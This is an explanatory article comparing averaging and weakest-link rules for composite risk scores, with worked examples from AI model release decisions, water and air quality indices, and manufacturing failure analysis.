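# Weakest-link and averaging rules in composite risk scores used for deployment decisions

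## How component ratings are combined into one score

A composite risk score is a single figure or grade that combines separate ratings of several components. Bank supervisors rate a bank's capital, management and liquidity, among other things, and give it one overall grade. Car-safety programmes crash-test a car model in several ways and give it one star rating. AI developers have rated models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological weapons, and have used the combined result to help decide whether to release a model. A deployment decision is a choice, based on the composite score, about whether to release, license, approve or expand something.

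The rule used to combine component ratings can change a deployment decision even when the ratings themselves stay the same. Under an averaging rule, the composite score is the weighted arithmetic mean of the components, so strength in one offsets weakness in another, which is usually called compensation. Under a weakest-link rule, the composite score equals the worst component, so compensation is impossible. Many schemes use an intermediate rule or combine the two.

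The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It deals with country rankings, but its ten steps also apply to banks and products. They run from a theory of what the score should measure, through normalising, weighting and aggregating, to presenting the result. The handbook lists among the drawbacks of composites that they may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if their construction is not transparent. Transparency alone does not solve this, because a reader who looks only at the average will miss a failing even when the method is fully published.

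### From measurements to a decision

For example, two systems, A and B, might each be rated on four components from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). System A scores 0.95 on three components and 0.20 on the fourth, while System B scores 0.75 on all four.

These scores already share a scale. Real components seldom do, and nobody can add euros to percentages, so the evaluator first has to normalise them. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, set out the two commonest methods:

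- min–max scaling: (raw value − lowest value in the sample) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)
- standardisation, or z-scores: (raw value − sample mean) ÷ standard deviation

Higher scores also have to mean the same thing on every component, either better or worse. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, rated the Italian regions on income, life expectancy, graduates, waste sorting and unemployment. They gave each region 100 plus ten times its z-score on each of the first four, and 100 minus ten times its z-score on unemployment, where more is worse. Starting from 100 also helps because some of the rules below need positive numbers, and a plain z-score is negative for anything below average.

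Normalising ratings before combining them can change the scores considerably. When A and B are the only systems in the sample, min–max scaling gives A a 1 and B a 0 on the first three components, where A is better, and the reverse on the fourth. A's mean falls from 0.7625 to 0.75, B's falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and both minimums become 0. Min–max scaling gives a 0 to the worst system on each component, however good its original rating, so a weakest-link rule applied afterwards gives a 0 to every system that is last on any component.

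A panel grades some components low, medium or high instead of measuring them. The worst of these grades is well defined as long as "medium" on one component is about as bad as "medium" on another. Averaging them requires converting them to numbers, and Munda and Nardo (2005) observe in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that developers sometimes assign these numbers arbitrarily.

The last step is to compare the composite score with a cutoff, τ. Where high scores are good, the rule is to deploy if the score is at least τ. Only A is deployed with an average and a cutoff of 0.76, and only B is deployed with a weakest-link rule and a cutoff of 0.5.

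### The rules and their formulas

Write q₁, q₂, …, qₙ for the n components and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for their weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The basic rules are:

- arithmetic mean = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ
- geometric mean = q₁^w₁ × q₂^w₂ × … × qₙ^wₙ, which with equal weights is the n-th root of the product
- product = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ
- minimum = the smallest of q₁, q₂, …, qₙ

The arithmetic mean for A is 3.05 ÷ 4 = 0.7625. The product is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20, about 0.17, and its fourth root is about 0.64. The last column of the table shows how low one of four equally weighted components can be if the other three are perfect and the composite score still reaches 0.75.

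| Rule | A | B | Ahead | Lowest component that can still pass at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.7625 | 0.75 | A | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.75 | B | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.32 | B | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

The product and the equally weighted geometric mean always put two systems in the same order when both have the same number of components. Their levels behave very differently. Ten components at 0.95 have a geometric mean of 0.95 and a product of 0.60, so a product with a cutoff of 0.75 would block a system that has nothing wrong with it. (The literature on pollution indices calls such a false alarm ambiguity, and the hiding of a dangerous component eclipsing.)

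In *Step 6 Aggregation methods*, a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, Caperna compares the arithmetic and geometric means using three dishes. The first scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, the second scores 1 for safety and 10 for taste, and the third scores 5 for both. The arithmetic mean ties the first two at 5.5, ahead of the third at 5.0. The geometric mean gives 4.2, 3.2 and 5.0, which puts the third dish first. A diner can tolerate bland food but not unsafe food, yet both formulas treat safety and taste alike. A designer who wants to treat them differently has to add something to the formula.

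The two means and the minimum are members of one family, the power means, which Mazziotta and Pareto write as

M(p) = (w₁q₁ᵖ + w₂q₂ᵖ + … + wₙqₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much compensation the rule allows. At p = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean. At p = 0 it is undefined because it contains 1/p, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. For p near 0, qᵖ is approximately 1 + p × ln q, so the logarithm of M(p) is approximately (1/p) × p × (w₁ ln q₁ + … + wₙ ln qₙ). The p's cancel, leaving the logarithm of the geometric mean.

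For the other end of the family, take the smallest component, m, outside the bracket:

M(p) = m × (w₁(q₁/m)ᵖ + … + wₙ(qₙ/m)ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p goes to minus infinity, the p-th power of every ratio above 1 tends to 0, so only the smallest component's weight remains in the bracket. That weight raised to the power 1/p tends to 1, so M(p) tends to m, the smallest rating, regardless of the weights.

System B scores 0.75 at every p because its components are equal. System A's score falls from 0.7625 at p = 1 to 0.64 at p = 0, 0.49 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean) and 0.23 at p = −10, and approaches 0.20 as p decreases further. The two systems tie at p ≈ 0.87, so lowering p slightly from 1 (plain averaging) puts B ahead.

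Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) show in *A new class of composite indicators* that a power mean is an ordinary average taken on a transformed scale. The evaluator transforms each component q to (qᵖ − 1)/p, or to its logarithm when p = 0, averages the results and transforms the average back. When p is negative, the transformation shrinks differences between high values and enlarges differences between low ones. At p = −1, the step from 0.20 to 0.30 is about thirteen times as large on the transformed scale as the step from 0.85 to 0.95.

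A geometric mean is zero if any component is zero. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) combined ten published ability scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, and got 58% with the arithmetic mean and 16% with the geometric mean. GPT-5 had scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so Fourati replaced that zero with one millionth before calculating the geometric mean. The 16% depends on this choice. Using one thousandth instead would roughly double it, since the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. Fourati also notes that the minimum has a drawback as a measure of progress, because it changes only when the worst component changes.

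Mazziotta and Pareto prefer to publish the whole interval from the minimum to the arithmetic mean instead of choosing one exponent. In their 2017 data, Valle d'Aosta is ahead of Liguria on the mean (101.2 against 100.6) but behind it on the minimum (89.4 against 92.4), so the order of the two regions depends on the rule. Calabria's minimum (81.7) is higher than Sicily's mean (81.6), so Calabria ranks ahead under every power mean in that range. The width of the interval measures how uneven a profile is. A's interval runs from 0.20 to 0.7625, while B's is a single point because its component ratings are all equal.

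All this assumes that high scores are good. When high scores mean risk, the worst component is the largest, so the weakest-link rule becomes the maximum. Restated as risks (one minus each score), A is 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80, and B is 0.25 throughout. Their arithmetic means are 0.2375 and 0.25, and their maximums are 0.80 and 0.25. The geometric mean makes A look far safer than B, at 0.10 against 0.25, because an exponent below 1 pulls the result towards the small numbers, which here are the low risks. A designer who wants to penalise a single high risk has to use an exponent above 1. The quadratic mean (p = 2), for example, gives 0.40 for A and 0.25 for B.

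### Why an average cannot protect a critical component

Giving the fourth component more weight corrects the ranking of A over B, but no choice of weights works for every pair. If the fourth component has weight w and the other three share the rest, A scores 0.95 − 0.75w, which drops below 0.75 once w exceeds 4/15, or about 0.27. Lonkar (2026) gives a short proof that this approach can't work in general in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements.

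Suppose a composite score is a weighted arithmetic mean of two or more components, each scored from 0 to 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. Whichever component is considered critical, one system can have a higher composite score than another while scoring lower on that component.

*Proof.* Suppose the first system scores 0 on the critical component j and 1 on every other component. Its composite score is 1 − wⱼ, which is above 0. Suppose the second system scores b on every component, where 0 < b < 1 − wⱼ. Its composite score is b, so the first system ranks higher even though it scores 0 on component j and the second scores b.

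Raising the fourth weight to 0.4 puts B safely ahead of A. But a system with perfect scores on three components and zero on the fourth still gets 0.60, which ranks it above a system that scores 0.55 on every component.

It is easy to read too much into this. The minimum can also rank a system higher although it is worse on one given component. The profile 1, 1, 1, 0.5 has a minimum of 0.5, and the profile 0.4, 1, 1, 0.6 has a minimum of 0.4, so the first ranks higher while its fourth component is worse. What the minimum does protect is the cutoff. If the minimum reaches τ, every component reaches τ. If a weighted mean reaches τ, component j is certain only to reach

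1 − (1 − τ)/wⱼ

and when that expression is zero or negative the cutoff guarantees nothing about j. With four equal components, a cutoff of 0.90 on the mean guarantees 0.60 on each. With ten equal components the same cutoff guarantees 0. The more thorough the list of components, the less an average promises about any one of them.

The proposition leads Lonkar to the sensible conclusion that a composite score may be used to rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, but not to establish that they meet them.

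### What the weights in an average mean

Munda and Nardo show that the weights in a weighted average set rates of exchange between components. They cannot express how important each component is, although people who set weights usually think they do. Losing one unit on component j lowers the composite score by wⱼ, and gaining one unit on component r raises it by wᵣ, so a system that loses one unit on j must gain wⱼ/wᵣ units on r to keep the same score. This ratio is the same everywhere on the scale, whether the system is superb on j or close to failing. If the ratio is 2, a loss of half a unit on j cancels a gain of one unit on r.

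The rate of exchange between two components of a score depends on their units, even when their importance stays the same. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index that combines GDP with the percentage of protected species. Its designers decide that 100 million euros of GDP make up for the loss of one percentage point of protected species. If they then measure GDP per head in a country of a million people, the same trade-off becomes 100 euros per head for one point, and the weight on GDP has to change enormously to preserve it. Dividing each figure by that of the leading country does not remove the problem. On total GDP, where the leader has 100,000 million euros, the amount traded for one point is 0.001 of the leader's figure. On GDP per head, where a different country leads with 32,000 euros, it is 0.003125, about three times as much.

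The consistent way to set weights for an average is therefore to ask about trade-offs. The evaluator compares pairs of profiles, adjusts one until both seem equally good, and solves for the weights. With n components, this takes n − 1 such judgements, plus the condition that the weights add up to 1. An evaluator who finds A and B equally acceptable has thereby given the fourth component a weight of 4/15. Weights cannot express the view of an evaluator who would reject A however well it scored on the other components. Munda and Nardo concede that the method is laborious and that it fails when the scores are uncertain. They suspect this is why practitioners still treat weights as measures of importance.

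A component's stated weight can also differ greatly from its influence on a ranking. Saltelli and colleagues measured this influence in the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking. For each component, they calculated how much the variance of the final score would be expected to shrink if that component were held fixed, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Recruiters' opinions had a stated weight of 10% but an influence of 24%, while the ratio of staff to students had a stated weight of 20% but an influence of 9%. Whatever its weight, a component hardly affects the order of candidates who all score much alike on it. If a component rises and falls with others, its influence includes some of theirs.

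For designers who insist on weights that express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend a voting method that goes back to Condorcet. The evaluator compares systems in pairs, and the better system on each component gets that component's full weight, regardless of the size of the gap. The method is non-compensatory in their sense, but a system can still win despite a disastrous score on one component. If A beats B on three of four equally weighted components, it wins by 0.75 to 0.25, even if it scores 0 on the fourth.

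The geometric mean also lets a gain in one component offset a loss in another, but the rate depends on their scores. A small gain in component j offsets a loss (wⱼ/wᵣ) × (qᵣ/qⱼ) times as large in component r, so a gain counts for more when the component's score is lower. For A, with equal weights, a small gain on the fourth component raises the combined score 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as much as the same gain on any other. Caperna gives the example of a country that scores 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. Adding one point to either water or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean from 6.7 to 7.0. The geometric mean rises from 4.9 to 5.1 if the point is added to water and to 5.9 if it is added to sanitation.

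### Floors, gates and cascades

A designer can keep the average and add floors to it. A floor is the minimum rating a component must reach for a given grade, whatever the average is. A system earns grade G if its composite score is at least τ(G) and each component qᵢ is at least fᵢ(G). For example, if the grade "good" requires a mean of 0.70 and no component below 0.50, B earns it. A has a higher mean, but one of its components is rated 0.20, so it receives a lower grade whose floor for that component is at most 0.20.

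A gate is a pass-or-fail condition on one component that can block deployment by itself. With gates, a system is deployed only if the composite score is at least τ and qⱼ is at least gⱼ for every gated component j. A system that falls below a floor loses its grade but isn't blocked. Unlike the minimum, gates also let the designer single out the components that matter. For example, a dish could be rated with a gate on safety and an average for everything else.

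Lonkar writes the gated rule as a product of ones and zeros, one factor for each condition, so a single zero makes the result zero. He applies the gate to an upper confidence bound on the error rate, because a test without errors does not prove that errors never occur. If n independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound U on the error rate solves (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05. Showing at 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 2,995 error-free trials. Using a separate 95% bound for each of several gates does not give 95% confidence that all the bounds hold.

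A cascade takes the components in order, so that an earlier result multiplies or limits what later ones can contribute. The multiplying form, for one leading component, is

C = q₁ × (w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)

with the weights w₂ to wₙ adding up to 1. In the limiting form, the first result sets a ceiling on the final score and the later components decide where below that ceiling the score falls. Order matters in a way that it does not under the other rules. Put A's weak component first and A scores 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, far behind B's 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. Put it last and A scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67, and is ahead again.

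### When every component must hold

People often defend the weakest-link rule with an old saying. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), a paper on AI evaluation, quotes it from the measurement theorist Kane: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link." If the scores are probabilities and the outcome is good only if every component holds, the saying overstates the chain's strength, because the probability of a good outcome is at most the lowest score and usually lower.

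Let q₁, …, qₙ be the probabilities that each component holds. All of them can hold together no more often than any single one does, so the chance that all hold is at most the smallest q. At the other end, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure, (1 − q₁) + … + (1 − qₙ). Subtract this from 1 and the result is

max(0, q₁ + … + qₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all hold ≤ min(q₁, …, qₙ)

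If the components fail independently of one another, the chance is exactly the product.

For B, the bounds are 0 and 0.75, and the product is 0.32. The upper bound applies if all four components fail in the same quarter of cases and work in the rest. The lower bound applies if each component fails in a different quarter, so every case has one failure. For A, the bounds are 0.05 and 0.20, and the product is 0.17.

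The minimum is the highest possible estimate of the chance that everything in such a chain works, because it assumes that the failures overlap as much as they can. An evaluator who reports 0.75 for B based on its weakest link is therefore reporting the best case. Many people consider the minimum the most cautious rule, which is true among the power means, since no other power mean gives a lower score.

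The lower bound on the chance of success equals n times the arithmetic mean, minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Ranking systems by their equally weighted mean is therefore the same as ranking them by this guaranteed minimum, apart from ties at zero. A is guaranteed to work at least 5% of the time, while B's guaranteed minimum is zero. This is not a reason to deploy A, which works at most 20% of the time, but it shows that which rule is "cautious" depends on what the scores measure and how the components' failures are related.

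The same reasoning applies when each component is the probability of a separate harm. The chance of at least one harm lies between the largest component and the sum of the components (capped at 1), so the maximum is again the most optimistic estimate. For B, the maximum is 0.25, but the chance of at least one harm is 0.68 if the harms are independent and 1 in the worst case.

Reynolds argues that evaluators of AI often skip the first question, which is whether the components form a chain at all. A benchmark may show that a model answers legal questions well, and a law firm may separately show that its lawyers catch errors in a sample of its own cases. Both findings can be sound and still not form a chain, because the tested model, the cases and the outcomes differ. Multiplying the two figures would then give a precise number that doesn't measure anything in particular. When the components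 do form a chain, where the combined score falls between the bounds depends on how much their failures coincide, as with correlated loan defaults, and the component scores contain no information about that.

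## Water and air quality indices

Environmental scientists have argued about averaging and weakest-link rules for about fifty years. They measure a river or a city's air in many ways, but a swimmer or a person with asthma usually wants one answer. Scientists therefore convert each measurement into a normalised component score, called a sub-index, and combine the sub-indices.

### Eclipsing and ambiguity

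In a 1978 book on environmental indices, Wayne Ott defined two ways that combining sub-indices into one score can mislead. Eclipsing occurs when at least one sub-index shows unacceptable pollution but the composite score looks acceptable. Ambiguity occurs when every sub-index is acceptable but the composite score is not.

Suppose that higher scores mean more pollution, and that 100 is the limit for each pollutant and for the composite. A site with sub-indices of 150 and 30 has an average of 90, so it passes although one pollutant is 50% over its limit, which is called eclipsing. If the index adds the sub-indices instead, a site that scores 60 on both pollutants gets 120 and fails although neither pollutant is over its limit, which is called ambiguity. An average never causes ambiguity because it can't exceed its largest component, and a sum of positive scores never causes eclipsing because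 it can't be smaller than its largest component.

The only rule that avoids both eclipsing and ambiguity wherever the limit is set is to make the composite equal the highest sub-index, or the lowest where high scores mean clean water. If the composite were lower than the highest sub-index, a limit between the two would produce eclipsing, and if it were higher, a limit between the two would produce ambiguity. This argument assumes that a given score is equally bad on every component and that ambiguity is always an error. Air pollution casts doubt on both assumptions.

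### The National Sanitation Foundation index and Smith's minimum

The best-known water quality index dates from 1970, when Brown and colleagues developed it for the US National Sanitation Foundation (NSF), which sets public-health standards. They asked a panel of 142 water specialists what to measure, how much weight to give each measurement and how quality falls as each one worsens. The result was nine components:

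- dissolved oxygen (weight 0.17)
- faecal coliform bacteria (0.16)
- acidity and biochemical oxygen demand (0.11 each)
- temperature change, phosphate and nitrate (0.10 each)
- turbidity (0.08)
- total solids (0.07)

A curve converts each measurement to a score from 0 to 100, and the index is the weighted sum of these scores. A river is "excellent" at 90 or above, "good" from 70, "medium" from 50, "bad" from 25 and "very bad" below 25.

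With these weights, a river that scores 0 for faecal bacteria and 100 for everything else gets 84, which is rated "good". The developers later proposed a weighted product, which gives that river a 0. If the river scores 10 for bacteria instead, the product is much higher, as the table below shows.

D. G. Smith, who worked on New Zealand rivers, dropped the weights in 1990. He produced a separate index for each use of the water, such as drinking supply or aquatic habitat. Each index uses curves, based on expert consensus, that show how suitable the water is at different levels of each variable. The composite score is the lowest suitability score for any variable. *Suitability of NZ rivers for contact recreation*, from New Zealand's National Institute of Water and Atmospheric Research (NIWA), calls this an important innovation because it avoids weights, which are "necessarily arbitrary – and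 contentious!"

The minimum also suits the purpose of Smith's index, because water with too many bacteria is unfit for swimming however clear it is. Munda and Nardo showed that a weight is a rate of exchange between indicators, but no amount of clarity can make up for the bacteria. Smith moved the judgement out of the weights and into the curves that convert measurements to scores, because the minimum works only if a 40 for turbidity is about as bad for a swimmer as a 40 for bacteria.

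The table applies four rules to three invented rivers, using the NSF weights for the sum and the product. The harmonic square mean is one of the compromises later authors proposed.

| Rule | Bacteria 10, other eight 90 | Bacteria 10, other eight 50 | All nine 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 77 (good) | 44 (bad) | 60 (medium) |
| Weighted product | 63 (medium) | 39 (bad) | 60 (medium) |
| Harmonic square mean | 29 (bad) | 26 (bad) | 60 (medium) |
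| Minimum | 10 (very bad) | 10 (very bad) | 60 (medium) |

The measurements for the river in the first column never change, yet it is good, medium, bad or very bad depending on the formula.

### What the minimum leaves out

The main objection to the minimum is that it can give very different rivers the same score, as it does for the first two rivers in the table, which differ greatly on eight of nine components. Swamee and Tyagi wrote in *Describing water quality with aggregate index* (2000) that the minimum is free of eclipsing but fails to give a composite picture of the water. If an authority spent ten years improving everything except the bacteria, its score would not improve.

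This matters most when the index measures progress. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regularly uses a water quality index to estimate the value of its regulations. In *Water quality indices and benefit-cost analysis*, Walsh and Wheeler (2013) say they were the first to compare aggregation rules in that setting. Suppose a regulation changes a river's readings from those in the second column to those in the first. The index rises by 34 points under the weighted sum, 25 under the weighted product, 2 or 3 under the harmonic square mean and none under the minimum. An economist who values each point equally would find the regulation worthwhile or worthless depending on the rule.

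The objection matters little to the swimmer, since the river is unfit for swimming before and after. The two users need different information, which a single number can't provide.

The intermediate formulas try to keep some of the minimum's severity while letting every component count. The harmonic square mean, which Dojlido and colleagues used in 1994 and the state of Oregon later adopted, is

√(n ÷ (1/q₁² + 1/q₂² + … + 1/qₙ²))

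This is the power mean with p = −2. A component at 10 adds 0.01 to the sum in the bracket, while a component at 90 adds about 0.0001.

The compromise becomes less sensitive to a single bad score as components are added. If one component scores 20 and the rest score 100, the result is 38 with four components and 52 with nine. Five extra perfect scores move the river's rating from bad to medium, although its pollution has not changed. *Improved Method for Aggregation of Water Quality Subindices* (2007) uses the term "rigidity" for a related problem, in which designers add variables to address a specific concern and the formula then distorts the result. Taking the minimum avoids this particular weakness, because an extra component changes the result only if it scores lower than all the others.

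NIWA knew of no case in which anyone had applied Smith's index, or a later bathing index with the same design, and suggested that water managers at the time did not see the need for such tools. It is therefore hard to judge how well the minimum rule works in practice, and the case for using it in water indices rests on the argument about fitness for use.

### The US Air Quality Index

Air quality indices have been used far more than water quality indices. In the United States, EPA's *Appendix G to Part 58*, last revised in March 2024, requires metropolitan areas of more than 350,000 people to publish an Air Quality Index (AQI) every day. The index covers ozone, fine particles (PM2.5, less than 2.5 micrometres across), coarser particles, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. High values mean pollution, so the weakest-link rule takes the maximum of the pollutants' index values.

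For each pollutant, the agency finds the highest concentration at any monitor in the area and looks up the two breakpoints on either side of it. It then draws a straight line between them:

sub-index = I_low + (I_high − I_low) × (C − B_low) ÷ (B_high − B_low)

C is the concentration, B_low and B_high are the breakpoints, and I_low and I_high are the corresponding index values. For PM2.5, concentrations from 9.1 to 35.4 micrograms per cubic metre correspond to index values from 51 to 100. A day at 25 micrograms therefore gets 51 + 49 × 15.9 ÷ 26.3, or 81. An index value of 100 usually corresponds to the legal short-term standard for the pollutant. Values from 51 to 100 are "Moderate" and values from 101 to 150 are "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups".

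The published AQI is the highest sub-index. An AQI report must also name the pollutant responsible, which tells readers more than a minimum or maximum alone would. It does not have to list the other pollutants, so a day with several pollutants near the limit can look the same as a day with one.

Ontario's former air quality index used the same rule, and *Review of Air Quality Index and Air Quality Health Index* (Chen and Copes, 2013) gives an example from its records. On a June afternoon in 2006, the index was 45 in Sarnia because of ozone, with fine particles at 43 and sulphur dioxide at 23. On an April afternoon in 2003, it was also 45 in Belleville because of ozone, but fine particles were at 8 and sulphur dioxide was at 0. Chen and Copes would expect more illness in Sarnia.

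### Canada's Air Quality Health Index

Canada introduced a different kind of index in 2007, and Government of Canada's *About the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI)*, updated in May 2026, states that the whole country now uses it except Québec. The AQHI combines nitrogen dioxide, ozone and fine particles. Values from 1 to 3 mean low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 7 to 10 high and anything above 10 very high. Chen and Copes give the national formula:

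AQHI = (10 ÷ 10.4) × 100 × [(e^(0.000871 × NO₂) − 1) + (e^(0.000537 × O₃) − 1) + (e^(0.000487 × PM2.5) − 1)]

The two gases are in parts per billion (ppb) and the particles in micrograms per cubic metre, each averaged over three hours.

Researchers estimated the three small coefficients, one pollutant at a time, by comparing daily deaths with daily pollution in 12 Canadian cities during the 1990s. In their model, x units of a pollutant with coefficient β multiply the daily death rate by e^(βx). Subtracting 1 gives the extra deaths as a fraction of the usual number. For 10 ppb of nitrogen dioxide, this is e^0.00871 − 1, or about 0.9%. The formula adds the three fractions, converts the total to a percentage and rescales it so that a 10.4% increase in deaths equals 10 on the index. One point therefore represents roughly a 1% increase in daily deaths.

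At ordinary concentrations e^(βx) − 1 is almost the same as βx, which allows Chen and Copes to simplify the formula:

AQHI ≈ 0.084 × NO₂ + 0.052 × O₃ + 0.047 × PM2.5

This is a weighted sum, and its weights are exchange rates between pollutants. One ppb of nitrogen dioxide counts as much as 1.6 ppb of ozone because the model associates both amounts with the same number of deaths, so nobody had to decide which pollutant is more important.

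EPA uses the highest reading from any monitoring station in the area for each pollutant. The Government of Canada instead averages the stations for most communities, because people breathe air from several places as they move around during the day.

### Three days on both indices

The next table compares the indices on three invented days. The official averaging periods differ, so each concentration stays constant all day.

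| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide (ppb) | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Ozone (ppb) | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine particles (µg/m³) | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| US sub-indices, in the same order | 57, 67, 81 | 9, 19, 81 | 9, 19, 112 |
| US AQI | 81 (Moderate) | 81 (Moderate) | 112 (Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups) |
| Canadian AQHI | 9 (high) | 3 (low) | 4 (moderate) |

The US index gives Days 1 and 2 the same value, although Day 1 has six times as much nitrogen dioxide and three times as much ozone. On the Canadian index, nitrogen dioxide contributes 5.2 points to Day 1, ozone 3.1 and particles 1.2. The worst day is Day 3 on the US index but Day 1 on the Canadian one, so the day a person with asthma would avoid running depends on which index they use.

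Day 1 appears to fit Ott's definition of ambiguity, because the Canadian total signals high risk while every US sub-index is below 100. This would be a false alarm if each pollutant were harmless below its standard, but Chen and Copes report that extensive research has found no level below which these pollutants are harmless. If all three do some harm at every level, three acceptable readings can together do more harm than one unacceptable reading, and the high-risk signal is justified.

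A sum is as well justified for air as Smith's minimum is for water, because deaths from ozone and deaths from particles are the same kind of harm and can be added. Counting only the largest contribution understates the total. With three pollutants measured on a common scale of harm, the sum is between one and three times the maximum, and the two are close when one pollutant dominates. In Tiverton, a rural town in Ontario where most of the pollution is ozone, Chen and Copes found a correlation of 0.89 between the two kinds of index in the warm months. The correlation was much weaker in Toronto and Hamilton, where several pollutants were high together.

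For swimmers, either bacteria or murky water can rule out swimming by itself, and the minimum of their scores shows whether one does. Adding the two would not give a total that a swimmer could compare with a limit.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the rule

Air indices sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to whether they add pollutants or take the maximum. Chen and Copes calculated the AQHI and Ontario's own index for the province from 2003 to 2010. In Barrie, the AQHI was highest on 28 February 2003, when it reached 11 (very high risk) and nitrogen dioxide rose above 110 ppb. Ontario's own index peaked at 48 that day, which is moderate.

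At 110 ppb, nitrogen dioxide alone contributes 9.7 points to the AQHI, so a weakest-link rule on Canada's mortality scale would also have given a warning. Ontario's index gave none because its scale, which relied on a standard of 200 ppb, gave that concentration a sub-index of only 25. The current US breakpoints put it at 103, just over the limit. Most of the disagreement in Barrie came from normalisation, which happens before sub-indices are combined.

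The maximum depends heavily on these scales because it compares sub-indices directly. Chen and Copes point out that legal standards are compromises between health, cost and feasibility, and they found no consistent relationship between the standards and the risk to health. An ozone score of 90 and a particle score of 90 may therefore represent quite different amounts of harm. Revising the scales can also change a score when the air stays the same. The worked example in the US regulation still uses old ozone breakpoints and gives an AQI of 206, but the regulation's current table gives 226 for the same air.

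The Canadian sum also has weaknesses. Its coefficients come from models that each included only one pollutant, and nitrogen dioxide rises and falls with other pollutants in traffic fumes. The nitrogen dioxide coefficient probably includes some of the harm those pollutants do, so adding a separate term for particles may count some deaths twice. Pollutants may also strengthen or weaken each other's effects, which a plain sum can't represent. Chen and Copes conclude that the literature gives little support to adding single-pollutant estimates.

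They found some evidence that the AQHI tracks illness as well as deaths. In an Ontario study by To and colleagues, each one-point increase in the AQHI was associated with a 5.6% rise in outpatient visits for asthma on the same day and a 2.1% rise in hospital admissions. For the AQI they found only two peer-reviewed studies, one with a weak design and one that found no significant correlation with emergency visits for asthma. This favours the AQHI, but the comparison is weak because there are so few studies of the AQI.

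### Adding a worst-pollutant rule to the sum

The sum responds weakly to wildfire smoke because fine particles have the smallest coefficient. A concentration of 100 micrograms per cubic metre, which the US index rates at 182 ("Unhealthy"), adds only 4.8 points under the national formula. Chen and Copes report complaints in British Columbia that the index hardly reacted when particle levels rose. The three-hour average also slows its response. During smoke events, the Government of Canada now calculates the index every hour from fine particles alone.

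The Government of Alberta's *Air Quality Health Index* describes a system that starts with the national sum and overrides it when the hourly level of a single pollutant meets set criteria. In the original version, as Chen and Copes described it, Alberta replaced an index of 6 or less with a value of at least 7 whenever one pollutant exceeded the province's objective for it. The index can therefore reflect both the combined level of several moderate pollutants and a single severe one. The override also covers sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and hydrogen sulphide, which the national formula leaves out.

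## Failure analysis in manufacturing

Manufacturers rate three aspects of a single possible failure: how bad its effects would be, how often its cause is likely to arise, and how likely it is to go unnoticed. The components of a water or air index measure separate pollutants, any of which can do harm by itself, but a failure harms a customer only if it happens and gets past the checks. A weakest-link rule, which here means taking the maximum rating, would make little sense, because a lethal failure that never happens would score as badly as one that happens every day.

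Manufacturers analyze failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military introduced it in 1949, engineers used it on the Apollo missions in the 1960s, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Carmakers now require it of their suppliers.

### How engineers rate a failure

A team analyses a design, or the process for making it, preferably before releasing either. It lists the ways each part or step can fail and traces each failure from its cause to its effect. One failure mode mentioned by Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, is a headlight switch that sticks in the "on" position in cold weather. The cause might be grease that stiffens, and the effect a flat battery. The team then gives three ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst:

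- severity (S): how bad the effect is
- occurrence (O): how often the cause is likely to arise, given the existing preventive measures
- detection (D): how hard it is for the existing checks to catch the cause or the failure

Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* gives an older severity scale, on which a 1 is a failure that the customer will probably not notice, a 4 to 6 is one that causes some dissatisfaction, and a 7 or 8 is one that may stop the product from working. *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) describes the car industry's current scale, on which a 10 means danger to life and a 9 means a breach of the law.

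An FMEA can run to hundreds of lines. The team can't work on all of them at once, so it gives each line a composite score.

### The Risk Priority Number

The traditional score is the Risk Priority Number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

It ranges from 1 to 1,000. Teams start with the highest number and work down until they run out of time or money.

The ratings for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings would be correct if they were quantities. If O were the number of times a year that the cause arises, D the probability that the checks miss it, and S the cost of each failure that gets through, the product would be the expected cost per year.

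Suppose one failure mode is rated 10/2/2 (severity, occurrence, detection) and another 4/4/4. Their RPNs, the products of the three ratings, are 40 and 64, so the team works on the second first. The arithmetic means, 4.7 and 4.0, would reverse the order. Like the geometric mean, the product makes uneven risk ratings look safer than even ratings with the same arithmetic mean.

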